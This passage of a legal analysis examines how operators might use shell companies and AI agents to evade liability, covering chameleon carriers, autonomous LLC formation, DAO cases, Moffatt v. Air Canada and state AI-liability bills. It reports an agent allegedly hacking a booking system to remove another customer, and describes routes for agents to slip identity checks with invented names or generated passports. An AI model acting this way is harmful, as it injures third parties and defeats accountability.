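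A bill in Congress, the SAFE Act, would require FMCSA to study how common chameleon carriers are and build a tool to detect them at registration. FreightWaves' *New Senate bill targets ‘chameleon carriers’ that reopen to escape penalties* says the tool would check ownership, contact details, equipment, insurance and operational links. After the tool had been in use for two years, the Transportation Department's inspector general would measure its errors and any reduction in severe crashes. A House committee added the bill to a larger highway bill in May 2026. Two senators introduced an identical bill in July, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026), and The Trucker then reported that a trade group hoped the Senate would include it in the Senate's own highway bill. Another bill, introduced by September, would let the transportation secretary deactivate certain registration numbers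 immediately, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026).

### When a new company inherits old debts

Successor liability makes a new company liable for an earlier company's debts. Suppose a trucking company owes an injured woman $800,000, and its owner moves its only assets, trucks worth $100,000, to a new company for nothing. She could recover the value of the trucks under fraudulent transfer law. If the new company is the old one's successor, it owes her the full $800,000 and has to pay out of its future earnings too.

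Ordinarily a company that buys another's assets does not take on its debts. GAO lists four exceptions that most states recognize:

- The buyer agreed to take on the debts.
- The deal was really a merger.
- The new company is a "mere continuation" of the old one.
- The parties made the deal fraudulently to escape liability.

FMCSA usually relies on the third exception. In most states it has to show that the two companies have the same officers, directors and stockholders, so an owner can defeat the claim by putting the new company in a spouse's name. The federal test, called "substantial continuity", is broader. Its factors, none of which is essential, are whether the new company has kept the old one's employees, supervisors, premises, products, name, assets and general operations, and whether it presents itself to the public as the same business.

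Iguala would have met most of the federal factors, and the two companies had the same owner. But both were based in Houston, and under Texas law a buyer owes the seller's debts only if it expressly takes them on. FMCSA officials told GAO it was hard to win in Texas unless the carrier admitted to being a chameleon. Winning was also hard in New York if the old and new companies had operated at the same time. Officials suspected that some carriers chose their state of incorporation for this reason.

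A 2010 FMCSA ruling left it unclear whether the agency should use the state or the federal test, so its lawyers gathered evidence for both. In the southern region, cases that had taken three to six weeks began to take six to twelve months. In 2011 the agency proposed its own procedure for merging the records of related carriers, and it adopted the procedure in 2012. This helps the regulator, but an injured person suing for damages still generally depends on state law.

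The broader test would catch more evasion but could hurt honest buyers. Someone who pays a fair price for a failed carrier's trucks and hires its drivers may look like a successor. If buyers fear inheriting unknown debts, they will offer less for the trucks, and the failed company's creditors will collect less. Courts should therefore give most weight to who controls the new business and who profits from it, since an honest buyer can show that the old owner does neither.

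### Owners who stay hidden

Regulators and victims can use evidence of control only if they can find out who is in control. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily someone could set up a company anonymously. They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms that form companies for customers, in more than 180 countries. Under international standards, such firms should identify their customers. The researchers randomly varied the emails, for example by changing the customer's apparent background, mentioning the rules or offering extra money for secrecy.

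Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Someone seeking anonymity would therefore need fewer than five replies, on average, to find a firm that asked for no documents. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to ask for documents, and offering to pay extra made them less likely to. The researchers did not complete the purchases, so some firms might have asked for identification later. Still, because the study varied its requests at random, it gives good evidence that an international standard does little if nobody enforces it.

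The Corporate Transparency Act, passed at the start of 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the US Treasury's financial crimes office. A beneficial owner was anyone who ultimately held at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. Filing began in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company created in the United States. That left only foreign companies that register to do business there, and they do not have to name American owners.

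A federal appeals court ruled the Act constitutional in December 2025, but the ruling did not undo the exemption. Because the exemption is a regulation, the Treasury could withdraw it without new legislation. While it applies, someone who forms a hundred American companies for a hundred AI agents does not have to report owning any of them under the Act. Full reporting would have helped an injured stranger only indirectly, because the database was open mainly to government agencies and, in some cases, banks.

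### Numbers that follow directors

Australia has a similar problem with owners who close a company to avoid its debts and continue the business through a new one, which Australians call "phoenixing". The country introduced director identification numbers in November 2021. A director proves her identity once and keeps the same number for life, whichever companies she runs. Before that, a director could appear in the records under several spellings or a false name, which made it hard to see that the same person had run a series of failed companies.

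There is little evidence yet on whether director identification numbers have reduced phoenixing. In 2023 the government abandoned a costly overhaul of its business registers, which set back plans to link the numbers to company records. The numbers also identify directors rather than owners, so an owner can recruit someone else to serve as director. But the numbers still make repeated evasion harder, because each recruit has to prove their identity and risks legal trouble for the company's conduct, and a recruit who serves a hundred companies is easy to notice.

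A sanction attached to a company's name fails if the company can easily take a new one, and this is even easier for the operator of an AI agent than for a trucking company, because the operator has no trucks to repaint. After an agent harms someone, the operator can close its company and run a copy of the agent, with the same instructions and customers, in a new one. A rule therefore has to decide when the new agent counts as the same actor. Looking only for the same underlying model would catch too many people, because thousands of unrelated businesses may use it, just as millions of pairs of carriers shared an address. If the rule required an identical agent, the operator could avoid it by changing one line of the agent's instructions. Stronger evidence would be that the same people control the agent, serve the same customers with it and receive its earnings. Identifiers for agents, which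 a later section covers, would need to be tied to those people.

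## AI agents that form companies and open bank accounts

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a small project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed an American company on its own. TradeBytes (2026) and other outlets reported that Manfred also had a tax number, a federally insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. A victim or a regulator may be able to trace a responsible person through the steps in this process that still require a human.

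### What Manfred did

The company is apparently Aineko LLC of Ohio, a name JBizNews takes from ClawBank's post on X. ClawBank also said there that Manfred had acted without any direct instruction to form a company. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), Manfred applied on the website of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for an employer identification number (EIN), which a business uses to pay taxes and hire staff, and received it within seconds. Griffin (2026), in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, quotes the developer, Justice Conder, as saying that Manfred could already handle more than 30 cryptocurrencies and move the money into its bank account.

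Conder's part was probably larger than the announcement suggests. He built Manfred to trade cryptocurrency, and ClawBank supplied the software for filing forms and opening accounts. An agent that has a tool for forming companies and a goal that requires one may not need a direct instruction to use it. According to the blog Rentier Digital, which gives no source, Conder himself "filled a form".

Most of the story comes from ClawBank itself. Anyone can look up a company in Ohio's public register, but outsiders cannot easily check the tax number, the bank account or how much help Manfred had. ClawBank had a reason to stress the agent's independence, because it announced in the same post that other agents could now use its tools to start companies. Reports about the bank account also conflict. BlockEden.xyz reported that Manfred opened it in the company's name, but JBizNews reported that Manfred's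 online manifesto mentioned a bank account before the company existed. Either there were two accounts or the first one belonged to somebody else.

None of these reports names the owner of Aineko LLC. The Ohio record might not either, since Ohio does not require an LLC's founding papers to list its owners. Software cannot own a company, so the owner could be Conder, his firm Fraction Software or someone else.

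The tax number is better evidence that a human was involved. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* requires every applicant to name a "responsible party" who controls the business and its money. This must be a person with a taxpayer number, and stand-ins with little or no control over the business do not qualify. Manfred's company therefore needed a person's taxpayer number, although Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* reports that Manfred's account on X declared "I do not need permission to exist". BlockEden.xyz concludes that the form either named a human, in which case Manfred does not officially control the company, or contained something the IRS would consider inaccurate. ClawBank does not seem to have said which.

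Conder expected Manfred to start trading by the end of May 2026. There seems to be no public report that it did, or that any regulator has asked who owns the company.

### Forming a company in one conversation

Two commercial services launched the same month, and their makers explain much more clearly what the human does.

Meow, a financial technology company, launched its service on May 28. In *Form Your LLC in Claude* (2026), Crawford describes using it to form a company and open a bank account through Claude. He pasted in a prompt, and Claude asked him for the company's type, state, name and beneficial owner. Plaid, an identity-checking firm, then collected his Social Security number, driver's license and selfie through his phone, and told Claude only that he had passed. Claude filed the papers in Delaware, applied for an employer identification number and prepared the bank application,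 which Meow's partner bank reviewed before the account opened. Claude then issued a card with a $5,000 monthly limit and sent an invoice to a friend of Crawford's. Crawford calls the identity check "the only human-touch step", though he also told Claude whom to bill and for how much.

Banking law requires a person or a verified company to hold the account, as Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* explains, so the agent does not become the bank's customer. According to Arvanaghi's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (2026), agents cannot move money by themselves unless the owner allows it. The owner chooses which kinds of payment to permit and sets daily limits, and Meow logs what the agent does. Those records could help a stranger harmed by the agent show that the owner gave an unreliable agent too much freedom.

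The startup Naïve had launched a similar service on May 2. In *Introducing /llc* (2026), Dorje advertises forming a company "in one call", meaning a single request from the agent's software to Naïve's. But the request works only after every founder has opened a link and passed an identity check.

Dorje puts the state fee for a Wyoming LLC at roughly $100, plus Naïve's own charge, and the filing time at one to three business days. The hundred companies in the earlier example would therefore cost about $10,000 in state fees. Getting their tax numbers would take one person a hundred days, because the IRS issues only one number a day to each responsible party. If each company had a different responsible party, all the numbers could be issued in a day.

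Naïve also supplies each company's registered agent, a person or firm with an address in the state that accepts lawsuits and official letters on the company's behalf. Naïve scans what arrives and makes it available to the AI agent running the company. If the AI ignores a lawsuit or misreads the deadline, the company can lose by default before its owner has heard of the case. The victim then gets a quick judgment but still cannot collect more than the company has.

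### One LLC for each agent

Meow also gives its customers a reason to form many companies. In *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (2026), Crawford argues that an operator with two or more agents in commercial use should usually put each in a separate LLC, now that forming one takes about fifteen minutes. He expects this to simplify the books, because each agent's income and expenses would belong to one company, and to limit the operator's losses. A hijacked agent could empty only its own company's account, and a customer harmed by an agent could collect only from that agent's LLC.

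An operator could get the first two benefits without separate companies by giving each agent its own bank account and ledger inside a single company. A hijacked agent could then empty only the account it had access to. The agents' shared costs, such as servers, have to be divided up either way. The extra LLCs mainly add protection from injured customers and other creditors, through the same asset partitioning as in Carlton's taxi fleet.

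Crawford warns operators to keep separate accounts and never mix the companies' money, since a court might otherwise pierce the veil. But he has the agents' LLCs send their revenue to a parent company as often as the operator likes, and he does not discuss liability insurance or how much each LLC should keep to pay claims. Judge Keating objected to much the same practice in *Walkovszky*.

Crawford also leaves out claims that the operator was himself careless. An LLC does not block these claims, and they may be the most important ones against a small operator who personally sets up and supervises every agent.

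He makes a sensible exception for agents that share software and customers, calling them "arguably one agent running on three threads". If an operator put such agents in separate companies anyway, a victim could use the same reasoning to argue for enterprise liability.

Dorje goes further than Crawford and suggests a "disposable LLC" for a "high-risk experiment". Putting an experiment in a separate company can be prudent when only the investors can lose money. But if the experiment might injure strangers, Shavell's model predicts that an owner who can lose only the disposable company will take too little care.

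### The people behind Andon Market

An AI agent can also run a business without having a company of its own. An agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and art prints. Luna can set prices, order stock, schedule staff and use the shop's bank account. The shop's homepage describes it as "AI-owned" and gives Luna's title as "Owner".

The shop's legal arrangements are more ordinary. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who run the AI-testing company Andon Labs, signed the lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. Método Viral reports that they also helped with the licenses and permits. Luna chose the two full-time workers, but Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

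Luna cannot owe rent or wages, although Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, includes the sentence "If this store fails, it's my failure". If the shop closed before its three-year lease ended, the landlord would seek any unpaid rent from whoever signed the lease. If one of the workers carelessly injured a customer, Andon Labs would be liable as the employer, even if Luna had set the schedule and given the instructions.

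The agents still make mistakes. Lichtenberg describes how Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, took orders from about 25 journalists before a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before. The supplies arrived just in time. If an agent like Vendo orders too much, its suppliers can bill Andon Labs, but some of them might go unpaid if the agent traded through its own LLC that held $1,000.

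### Bayern's company without members

Manfred's company, Meow's customers and Andon Market all presumably have human owners somewhere. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might allow a company to do without them. He developed the argument in later articles, and the method has three main steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member, which is what the law calls an LLC's owner.
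2. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, under which it will do whatever a certain piece of software decides.
3. She withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

The software would still not be a legal person, but it would control one.

One obstacle is that LLC statutes often dissolve a company that has no members. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted in some form, does this after 90 days. Bayern replied that the Act lets an operating agreement change most of its rules and does not list this one among the exceptions. Two companies might also avoid the rule by owning each other, so that each has a member but no human owns either.

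John Nay, an AI entrepreneur, made a similar argument in a 2023 essay he co-wrote for *Science*. According to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), the essay argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, so a senior official in the leading state for company law is now considering the idea.

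Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, argue that courts would not read the statutes Bayern's way, because legislatures wrote them for people doing business together. A judge could conclude that legislatures did not mean to allow ownerless companies when they left a rule optional. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern replied that such objections misunderstand LLC statutes, which deliberately leave most matters to the operating agreement. His reading is plausible, but no court seems to have tested it on a company controlled by software, and judges sometimes reject a literal reading when it leads to a result nobody intended.

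A legislature could also settle the matter by requiring every LLC to have a human member. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that this would not work for long. States and countries compete for company fees, and a company can register in one place while doing business in another. If one state banned companies controlled by software, they could move to a state that allowed them. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, so they would also struggle to enforce a ban. LoPucki expected such companies to be most successful in crime because they cannot be imprisoned.

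States do compete for company registrations, and Delaware has since drafted a bill for companies managed by AI agents. But its proposed AIC would still have an owner, so the bill does not go as far as Bayern's method. LoPucki's argument also gives too little weight to institutions other than the states that register companies. When a company's responsible party changes, the company has 60 days to tell the IRS who the new one is. The founder who withdraws in Bayern's third step would therefore need another person to replace her on the tax records. A company that did not report the change might be able to keep using its old tax number for some time, but it would be breaking the rules once the 60 days had passed.

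An ownerless company might be no worse for an injured stranger than an ordinary shell. She could not pierce the veil to reach an owner, but no owner would be taking the profits out. If the company still held $500,000 that the software had earned, she could collect from that money. She could also sue the founder for carelessly setting up the company and leaving nobody to supervise it, but she would have to find the founder and prove the carelessness.

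### Software-run organizations without a company

An operator might decide not to form a company. Several groups have instead used decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, which run a project through software on a blockchain. Holders of the project's governance tokens vote on what it should do. Many DAOs never registered as companies, and some of their founders hoped this would leave regulators with nobody to pursue.

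The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures trading in the United States, tested this in *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*. The company bZeroX had created software for making leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices without the required registration. In 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control to a DAO later named Ooki DAO. In September 2022 the company and both founders agreed to pay a $250,000 penalty. The CFTC held Bean and Kistner personally responsible for what the DAO did after the handover, because voting with their tokens had made them members of an unincorporated association, a group that acts together without forming a company.

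The CFTC sued the DAO separately and delivered the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and an online forum. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so the CFTC's theory went uncontested. In June 2023 a judge entered a default judgment, ruling that the DAO was a "person" under the commodities statute, ordering it to pay $643,542 and having its website shut down. The order did not make individual token holders pay the penalty.

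Private victims have used partnership law in the same way. When two or more people run a business for profit as co-owners, most states treat them as partners even if they never meant to form a partnership, and each partner can owe all of the business's debts. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a thief had tricked a developer of the bZeroX software and stolen about $55 million in cryptocurrency, and users sued, saying the project had been careless about security. The judge let them proceed against the founders and two investors on the theory that holders of governance tokens were partners.

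In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Samuels sued Lido DAO and four of its investors after losing money on the DAO's tokens. Lido DAO runs software that lets people earn returns on the cryptocurrency Ether. The judge let the case continue against three investment firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, because they had allegedly taken a meaningful part in governing the DAO. He dismissed the claim against the fourth investor, whose alleged role was too small. He made both decisions before trial, based on Samuels's allegations.

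Suppose two people run a trading agent from a crypto wallet and share the profits without registering a company. If their business wrongfully causes $1 million of harm, each could owe the whole sum. Someone who runs the agent alone also has no company to shield him. Forming an LLC for $100 would remove much of the partners' exposure, so the DAO cases give operators a strong reason to use services like Meow's.

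### Where a human still has to appear

An agent setting up a business in the United States meets several checkpoints, and they differ in what they require of a human.

| Step | Who has to be involved |
|---|---|
| State filing | Someone to submit the form, often with no identity check |
| Registered agent | A person or firm with an address in the state |
| Tax number | A person who controls the business and has a taxpayer number |
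| US bank account | People who own or control the company, after an identity check |
| Self-held crypto wallet | Nobody |
| Registration abroad | Depends on the country and the firm handling it |

The tax number is the hardest of these for a chain of agents to get around. Since May 2019, companies have not been able to use their own EINs to obtain more (IRS, 2019). An agent that controls one company therefore cannot name that company as the responsible party for a second company run by a subagent. It has to give a human's details again, though it can use the same human each time.

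A registered agent is a much weaker check on a company's owner than a bank is. One firm can serve thousands of companies, and its job is to receive their mail, not supervise them. The bank checks the owner mainly when the account opens, so an owner can pass in a few minutes and then leave the AI agent to run the business.

An AI agent can set up a crypto wallet without an identity check, because any program can generate the secret key that controls one. The agent can then send and receive cryptocurrency without a bank. Converting large sums to dollars usually requires an exchange or bank that identifies its customers, so a wallet alone is less useful for paying wages or rent. A wallet is enough for an agent that deals only with other agents and online services.

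In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network writes that nearly every country expects whoever registers a company to be a person or an existing company. Britain, for example, asks for the name and address of each first shareholder. But where registration is entirely online, an agent could invent a name and generate a passport image. It could also hire a stand-in or buy a shelf company, which somebody registered earlier to sell. Knobel worries most about secrecy jurisdictions that might one day let AI agents form companies directly. In the *Global Shell Games* experiment, however, firms that ignored identification rules were more common in rich countries than in tax havens, so an agent might not need to look offshore.

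Knobel would require every company to have at least one human who proves their identity in person when the company registers and whenever its ownership changes. The second check would stop an agent from buying a company that had already passed the first. He would also make that human liable when nobody else is responsible. Current American checks do not create this liability, so a person whose selfie was used to open an LLC's account does not owe the LLC's debts merely because the bank knows her name. An injured stranger could use a court order to get that name and sue her for carelessness, but if the agent had only a wallet and a false identity, the stranger might never find anyone to sue.

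## The airline chatbot and state laws on AI liability

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that said they could not claim it after traveling. Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused, so Moffatt filed a claim with British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

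In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. That argument would also have failed if a human clerk had given the information. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took it to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He replied that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

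Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a tort that covers careless false statements. He found that the airline itself had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He therefore didn't have to decide whether software can be anyone's agent. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 for the difference in fares, with the rest being interest and fees.

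The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer. A company with records of thorough testing would have a stronger defense.

Air Canada could also afford to pay. If it had hired a subsidiary with $1,000 in assets to run the chatbot, the operator would actually have been a separate legal entity. Moffatt would probably still have won, because the answer appeared on the airline's own website. But a pedestrian injured by a subsidiary's agent would need another reason to hold the parent liable.

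### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has since ruled out the argument that Rivers rejected. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law applies to all kinds of AI, including simple chatbots.

In its analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the defense that the law now bars. Its one example of an attempt was Moffatt's case, though Air Canada never quite made that argument. The committee quoted a BBC article that presented Rivers's phrase "separate legal entity" as the airline's own words.

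Defendants keep their other defenses. They can offer evidence about what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it, and can show that another person or company was partly at fault. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that an earlier version of the bill would keep such evidence out of court. Senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify that defendants can present this evidence, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis.

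Under the law, a firm whose agent empties a stranger's bank account cannot argue that the agent decided to do it. The firm can still argue that no careful business would have expected the agent to do it. Both arguments rely on the agent's unpredictability, but the first would excuse a careless firm as well as a careful one, so the law is worth having even though it does not help a plaintiff prove carelessness. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the law but wanted a stronger one, wrote that this law would not make cases easier to prove.

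The law also does not address defendants who cannot pay. If the $1,000 company in the opening example ran the agent, it could not blame the agent's autonomy, but if it lost, it would pay only $1,000. Its parent might truthfully deny having developed, modified or used the AI, in which case the law would not apply to the parent.

A rich defendant can benefit from sharing the blame with a company that has almost no assets. In California, defendants who share fault each owe all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only their own share of noneconomic losses, such as pain. Suppose a victim has $600,000 in economic losses and $400,000 in noneconomic losses. A jury assigns 30% of the fault to a rich firm and 70% to a company with $1,000 in assets that ran an AI agent for the firm. The firm owes $600,000 plus 30% of $400,000, or $720,000. Only the company owes the remaining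 $280,000, and the victim will collect at most $1,000 of it.

### How far a firm answers for its software

Contracts are the easier case. The law firm Baker McKenzie points to the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, under which a contract that a program made without human review can be valid if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

When the agent is human, courts decide this kind of question by asking whether the agent had authority. An agent has actual authority if the principal gave it permission, and apparent authority if the principal led the other side to believe the agent had permission. If courts treat software the same way, a shop whose AI agent quotes a plausible price will probably have to honor it, even if the shop privately told the agent to charge more. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner who voluntarily honored the wrong prices his AI tools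 had quoted to customers.

A user cannot always pass on permission to enter someone else's computer system. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which a large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI agent that used customers' accounts on its site. A federal judge temporarily barred the agent, rejecting the argument that the agent necessarily inherited its users' permission. The order is on hold during an appeal.

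An injured stranger has no contract to enforce, so she needs a tort claim. If a human employee had harmed her, she would ask whether he was acting within the scope of his employment, which roughly means doing his job, even if badly or against orders. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* illustrates why this matters with the case of an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer.

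The agent's user had not asked for any hacking. If a company had sent an employee on the same errand, an American court might hold the company liable for the hacking, because the employee did it to complete his task. If the agent is only a tool, the customer who lost her place would have to show that the user was careless to give the agent so much freedom.

Victims would therefore gain a lot if courts treated AI agents like employees, but under the Restatement a program cannot be a legal agent. Kolt leaves aside whether agency law already applies to AI and uses it as a source of ideas for new rules. He cites Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin's view that people should not owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one, which is a good argument for extending the employer's rule to AI. But he warns that a firm might then escape liability by supervising its AI agents less, because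 a principal's liability depends on its control over the agent.

Kolt finds a more useful model in the Restatement's rule on a principal's own negligence, which makes a principal liable if it was careless in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. A similar rule for AI could cover the companies that design and deploy an agent. But the Restatement's rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt is unsure whether this limit suits agents whose behavior is hard to predict.

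He also suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. Considering ability to pay would help victims of judgment-proof companies, but it would also give firms another reason to keep their money in a separate company, unless courts counted the whole group's assets.

Kolt also sees a risk in holding specialized agents to a higher standard, as the law does with human specialists. Rich developers might avoid making specialized products and leave them to poorer companies whose agents are less safe. Ringleb and Wiggins suspected a similar shift toward small firms in hazardous industries.

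Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, regards AI agents as tools under current law, rejects the comparison with employees, and calls the discussion of vicarious liability "misplaced". He thinks negligence and product liability need only limited changes. He argues that people who never chose to deal with an agent should have a claim against both its developer and the business that deploys it. The more the developer tells that business about the agent's limits, the more care he would require the business to take.

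Product liability makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product, in some cases without proof of carelessness. Herbosch thinks courts will probably treat AI agents as products. This is less certain when the developer runs the agent and charges for the results, because that looks more like a service. Product liability excludes purely financial losses, and negligence law sometimes does too. Agents that trade, pay bills and sign contracts will cause many losses of this kind. Moffatt recovered a financial loss because the airline had made a careless statement to a customer, but a stranger who loses money because of an agent may have no such claim.

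Herbosch's approach would give victims a second defendant, who may have money when the first does not. It fails if the developer and the deployer are both small companies. He also suggests compulsory insurance or public subsidies to spread some of the cost, since society shares in AI's benefits. When a company has no assets, insurance would help victims more than any change in the definition of a product.

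For now, American victims will usually have to prove negligence. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if the courts see AI as socially useful. Another law professor, Anat Lior, said that courts can sometimes infer fault without examining the software, for example when a self-driving car runs a red light. That works for obvious mistakes, but fault may be harder to prove when an agent does something nobody anticipated. In the European Union, a directive that takes effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software.

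### One job passed through three agents

Anita Srinivasan argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website that lawmakers still assume a single agent with a known developer. An agent may now divide its task and pass the parts to other companies' agents, so no human chooses the combination of agents that does the work.

Suppose Dana, who owns an apartment building, asks her AI agent from company X to have the roof inspected. The agent hires an inspection agent from company Y, and Y's agent starts a third agent to fly a camera drone. The drone hits a pedestrian, who suffers $1 million of harm.

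The pedestrian's best target is probably Y. If Y had employed a human pilot, it would have been liable for his carelessness. Because software flew the drone, she has to show that Y itself was careless, perhaps by letting an agent fly over a busy street, or that a defect in the software caused the crash. Y cannot defend itself by calling the agent an independent contractor, because a program is legally neither a contractor nor an employee. So the objection that AI agents are not legal agents removes a defense for Y as well as a claim for the pedestrian.

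Suppose Y's agent instead hires company Z, which has $1,000 and runs a single flying agent. Z is a legal person, so Y can now treat it as an independent contractor and usually avoid liability for its wrongs. Putting each agent in its own LLC can therefore protect the firms that hire the agents as well as the agents' owners.

The independent-contractor rule has several exceptions that the pedestrian could try:

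- Y controlled how Z did the work, so a court should treat Z as its employee.
- Y chose a contractor that it should have known was incompetent.
- The work carried a special danger, and Z failed to take the necessary precautions.
- The law placed a safety duty on Y that it could not pass to anyone else.

Flying a drone above pedestrians might count as specially dangerous, although a court could decide that ordinary care makes it safe enough. The exception for careless selection is of limited use, because Z may have been competent until the accident, and its lack of money is a different problem. In *Becker v. Interstate Properties* (1977), a federal appeals court predicted that New Jersey would hold a developer liable for hiring a contractor that could not pay for an accident. A New Jersey appeals court later declined to follow that decision, and most courts do not require a firm to check whether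 its contractors can pay. The question deserves reconsideration if agents will hire one another within seconds, since software could check a contractor's insurance at almost no cost.

Dana is further removed from the accident. She owes Y the price of the inspection, but she did not control how Y or Z carried it out, so she has the contractor defense too. Her agent might have chosen Y carelessly, for instance by looking only at the price, but the pedestrian would have to show that Dana was careless in letting the software choose.

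Treating the software as Dana's legal agent might not settle the matter either. Kolt explains that a human agent can usually appoint subagents only in an emergency or if the principal seems to consent. Dana could argue that she never agreed to all this hiring, although someone who asks for a roof inspection presumably expects her agent to hire an inspector.

The pedestrian might also sue X, which built Dana's agent. A manufacturer that assembles a product from other companies' parts can be liable for defects in the finished product. Srinivasan questions whether this rule applies, because X never selected the other agents and the assembly happened during the task. A stronger argument would be that Dana's agent was itself defective because it hired contractors without checking them.

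Each of these claims requires evidence of the messages the agents exchanged, and Srinivasan points out that companies often keep no such records. She proposes compulsory logs whenever one agent hands work to another, verifiable identities for agents, and rules for dividing liability between developers. One possible rule is a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent, here X, is mainly responsible.

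The logs and identities would help the pedestrian find out who was at fault, but they might only prove that Z was, and Z has just $1,000. Of Srinivasan's proposals, joint liability would most help the pedestrian get paid. If X, Y and Z were all at fault and each owed the full $1 million, the pedestrian could collect from whichever had the money. The presumption against X would help less, because X could use the logs to rebut it.

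### Piercing the veil in Ohio's and Missouri's bills

If Y owned Z, the pedestrian could also ask a court to pierce Z's corporate veil. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would set out grounds for doing this when AI is involved. So would Missouri's "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", which legislators introduced in nearly identical versions as *Senate Bill No. 859* and *House Bill No. 1769*.

The bills in both states contain the same three grounds:

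- Someone intentionally undercapitalized an AI-related company to avoid paying damages.
- Someone used a corporate structure to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability for harm caused by AI.
- A parent or key stakeholder directly controlled decisions about the AI while trying to shield itself through layers of companies.

Under the Missouri bills, courts "may pierce the corporate veil" on any of these grounds if an AI system causes significant harm. The bills don't rule out the ordinary test, so a victim could use whichever suited her case. Under Ohio's bill, by contrast, parent companies have no liability through piercing "unless the person seeking to pierce the corporate veil demonstrates" one of the three grounds.

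Ohio's wording appears to protect parent companies, but it is unclear how far. It covers only violations of the bill's own chapter, so a victim who sued for ordinary negligence might still be able to use the existing test. Another clause bars companies from using corporate protections to evade responsibility for direct harm caused by AI. A court would have to decide whether that clause adds to the three grounds or only restates them.

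Whether "intentionally undercapitalized" is harder to prove than the existing test depends on the state. Courts applying Missouri law, as in *Radaszewski*, already treat thin capital as evidence of an improper purpose or of reckless disregard for other people's rights. Recklessness can therefore be enough under the existing test, while the bill requires an intention to avoid paying. But under the bill, the victim would not have to prove that the owner completely controlled the company. Missouri victims could also still use the existing test, so the new ground could only help them.

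Despite its protective wording, the bill could make piercing easier in Ohio, where the existing test is stricter. In *Dombroski v. WellPoint* (2008), the Ohio Supreme Court required proof that the owner had used control of the company to commit fraud, an illegal act or a similarly unlawful act. Forming a company with very little money is legal, so a victim who could prove only deliberate undercapitalization might lose today but win under the bill.

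Proving intention would still be difficult. An owner could say he put in whatever amount the formation service suggested. If an AI agent formed the company and chose the amount, he may never have thought about it, and nobody can attribute the necessary intention to the software, because under the bills an AI cannot bear liability. Intention would be easier to prove against someone who followed Dorje's advice and formed a "disposable LLC" for a "high-risk experiment". Legislators could avoid the problem with a test of whether the company had reasonable capital or insurance for its risks, whatever its owner intended.

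The second ground seems too broad. Every limited liability company deflects liability from its owners, so a literal reading would let courts pierce the veil in almost any case where AI caused serious harm. Judges would probably look for some deception or abuse. The third ground resembles the rule in *Bestfoods*, where a parent was liable if it ran the plant, but the victim would also have to show that the parent was trying to shield itself from liability.

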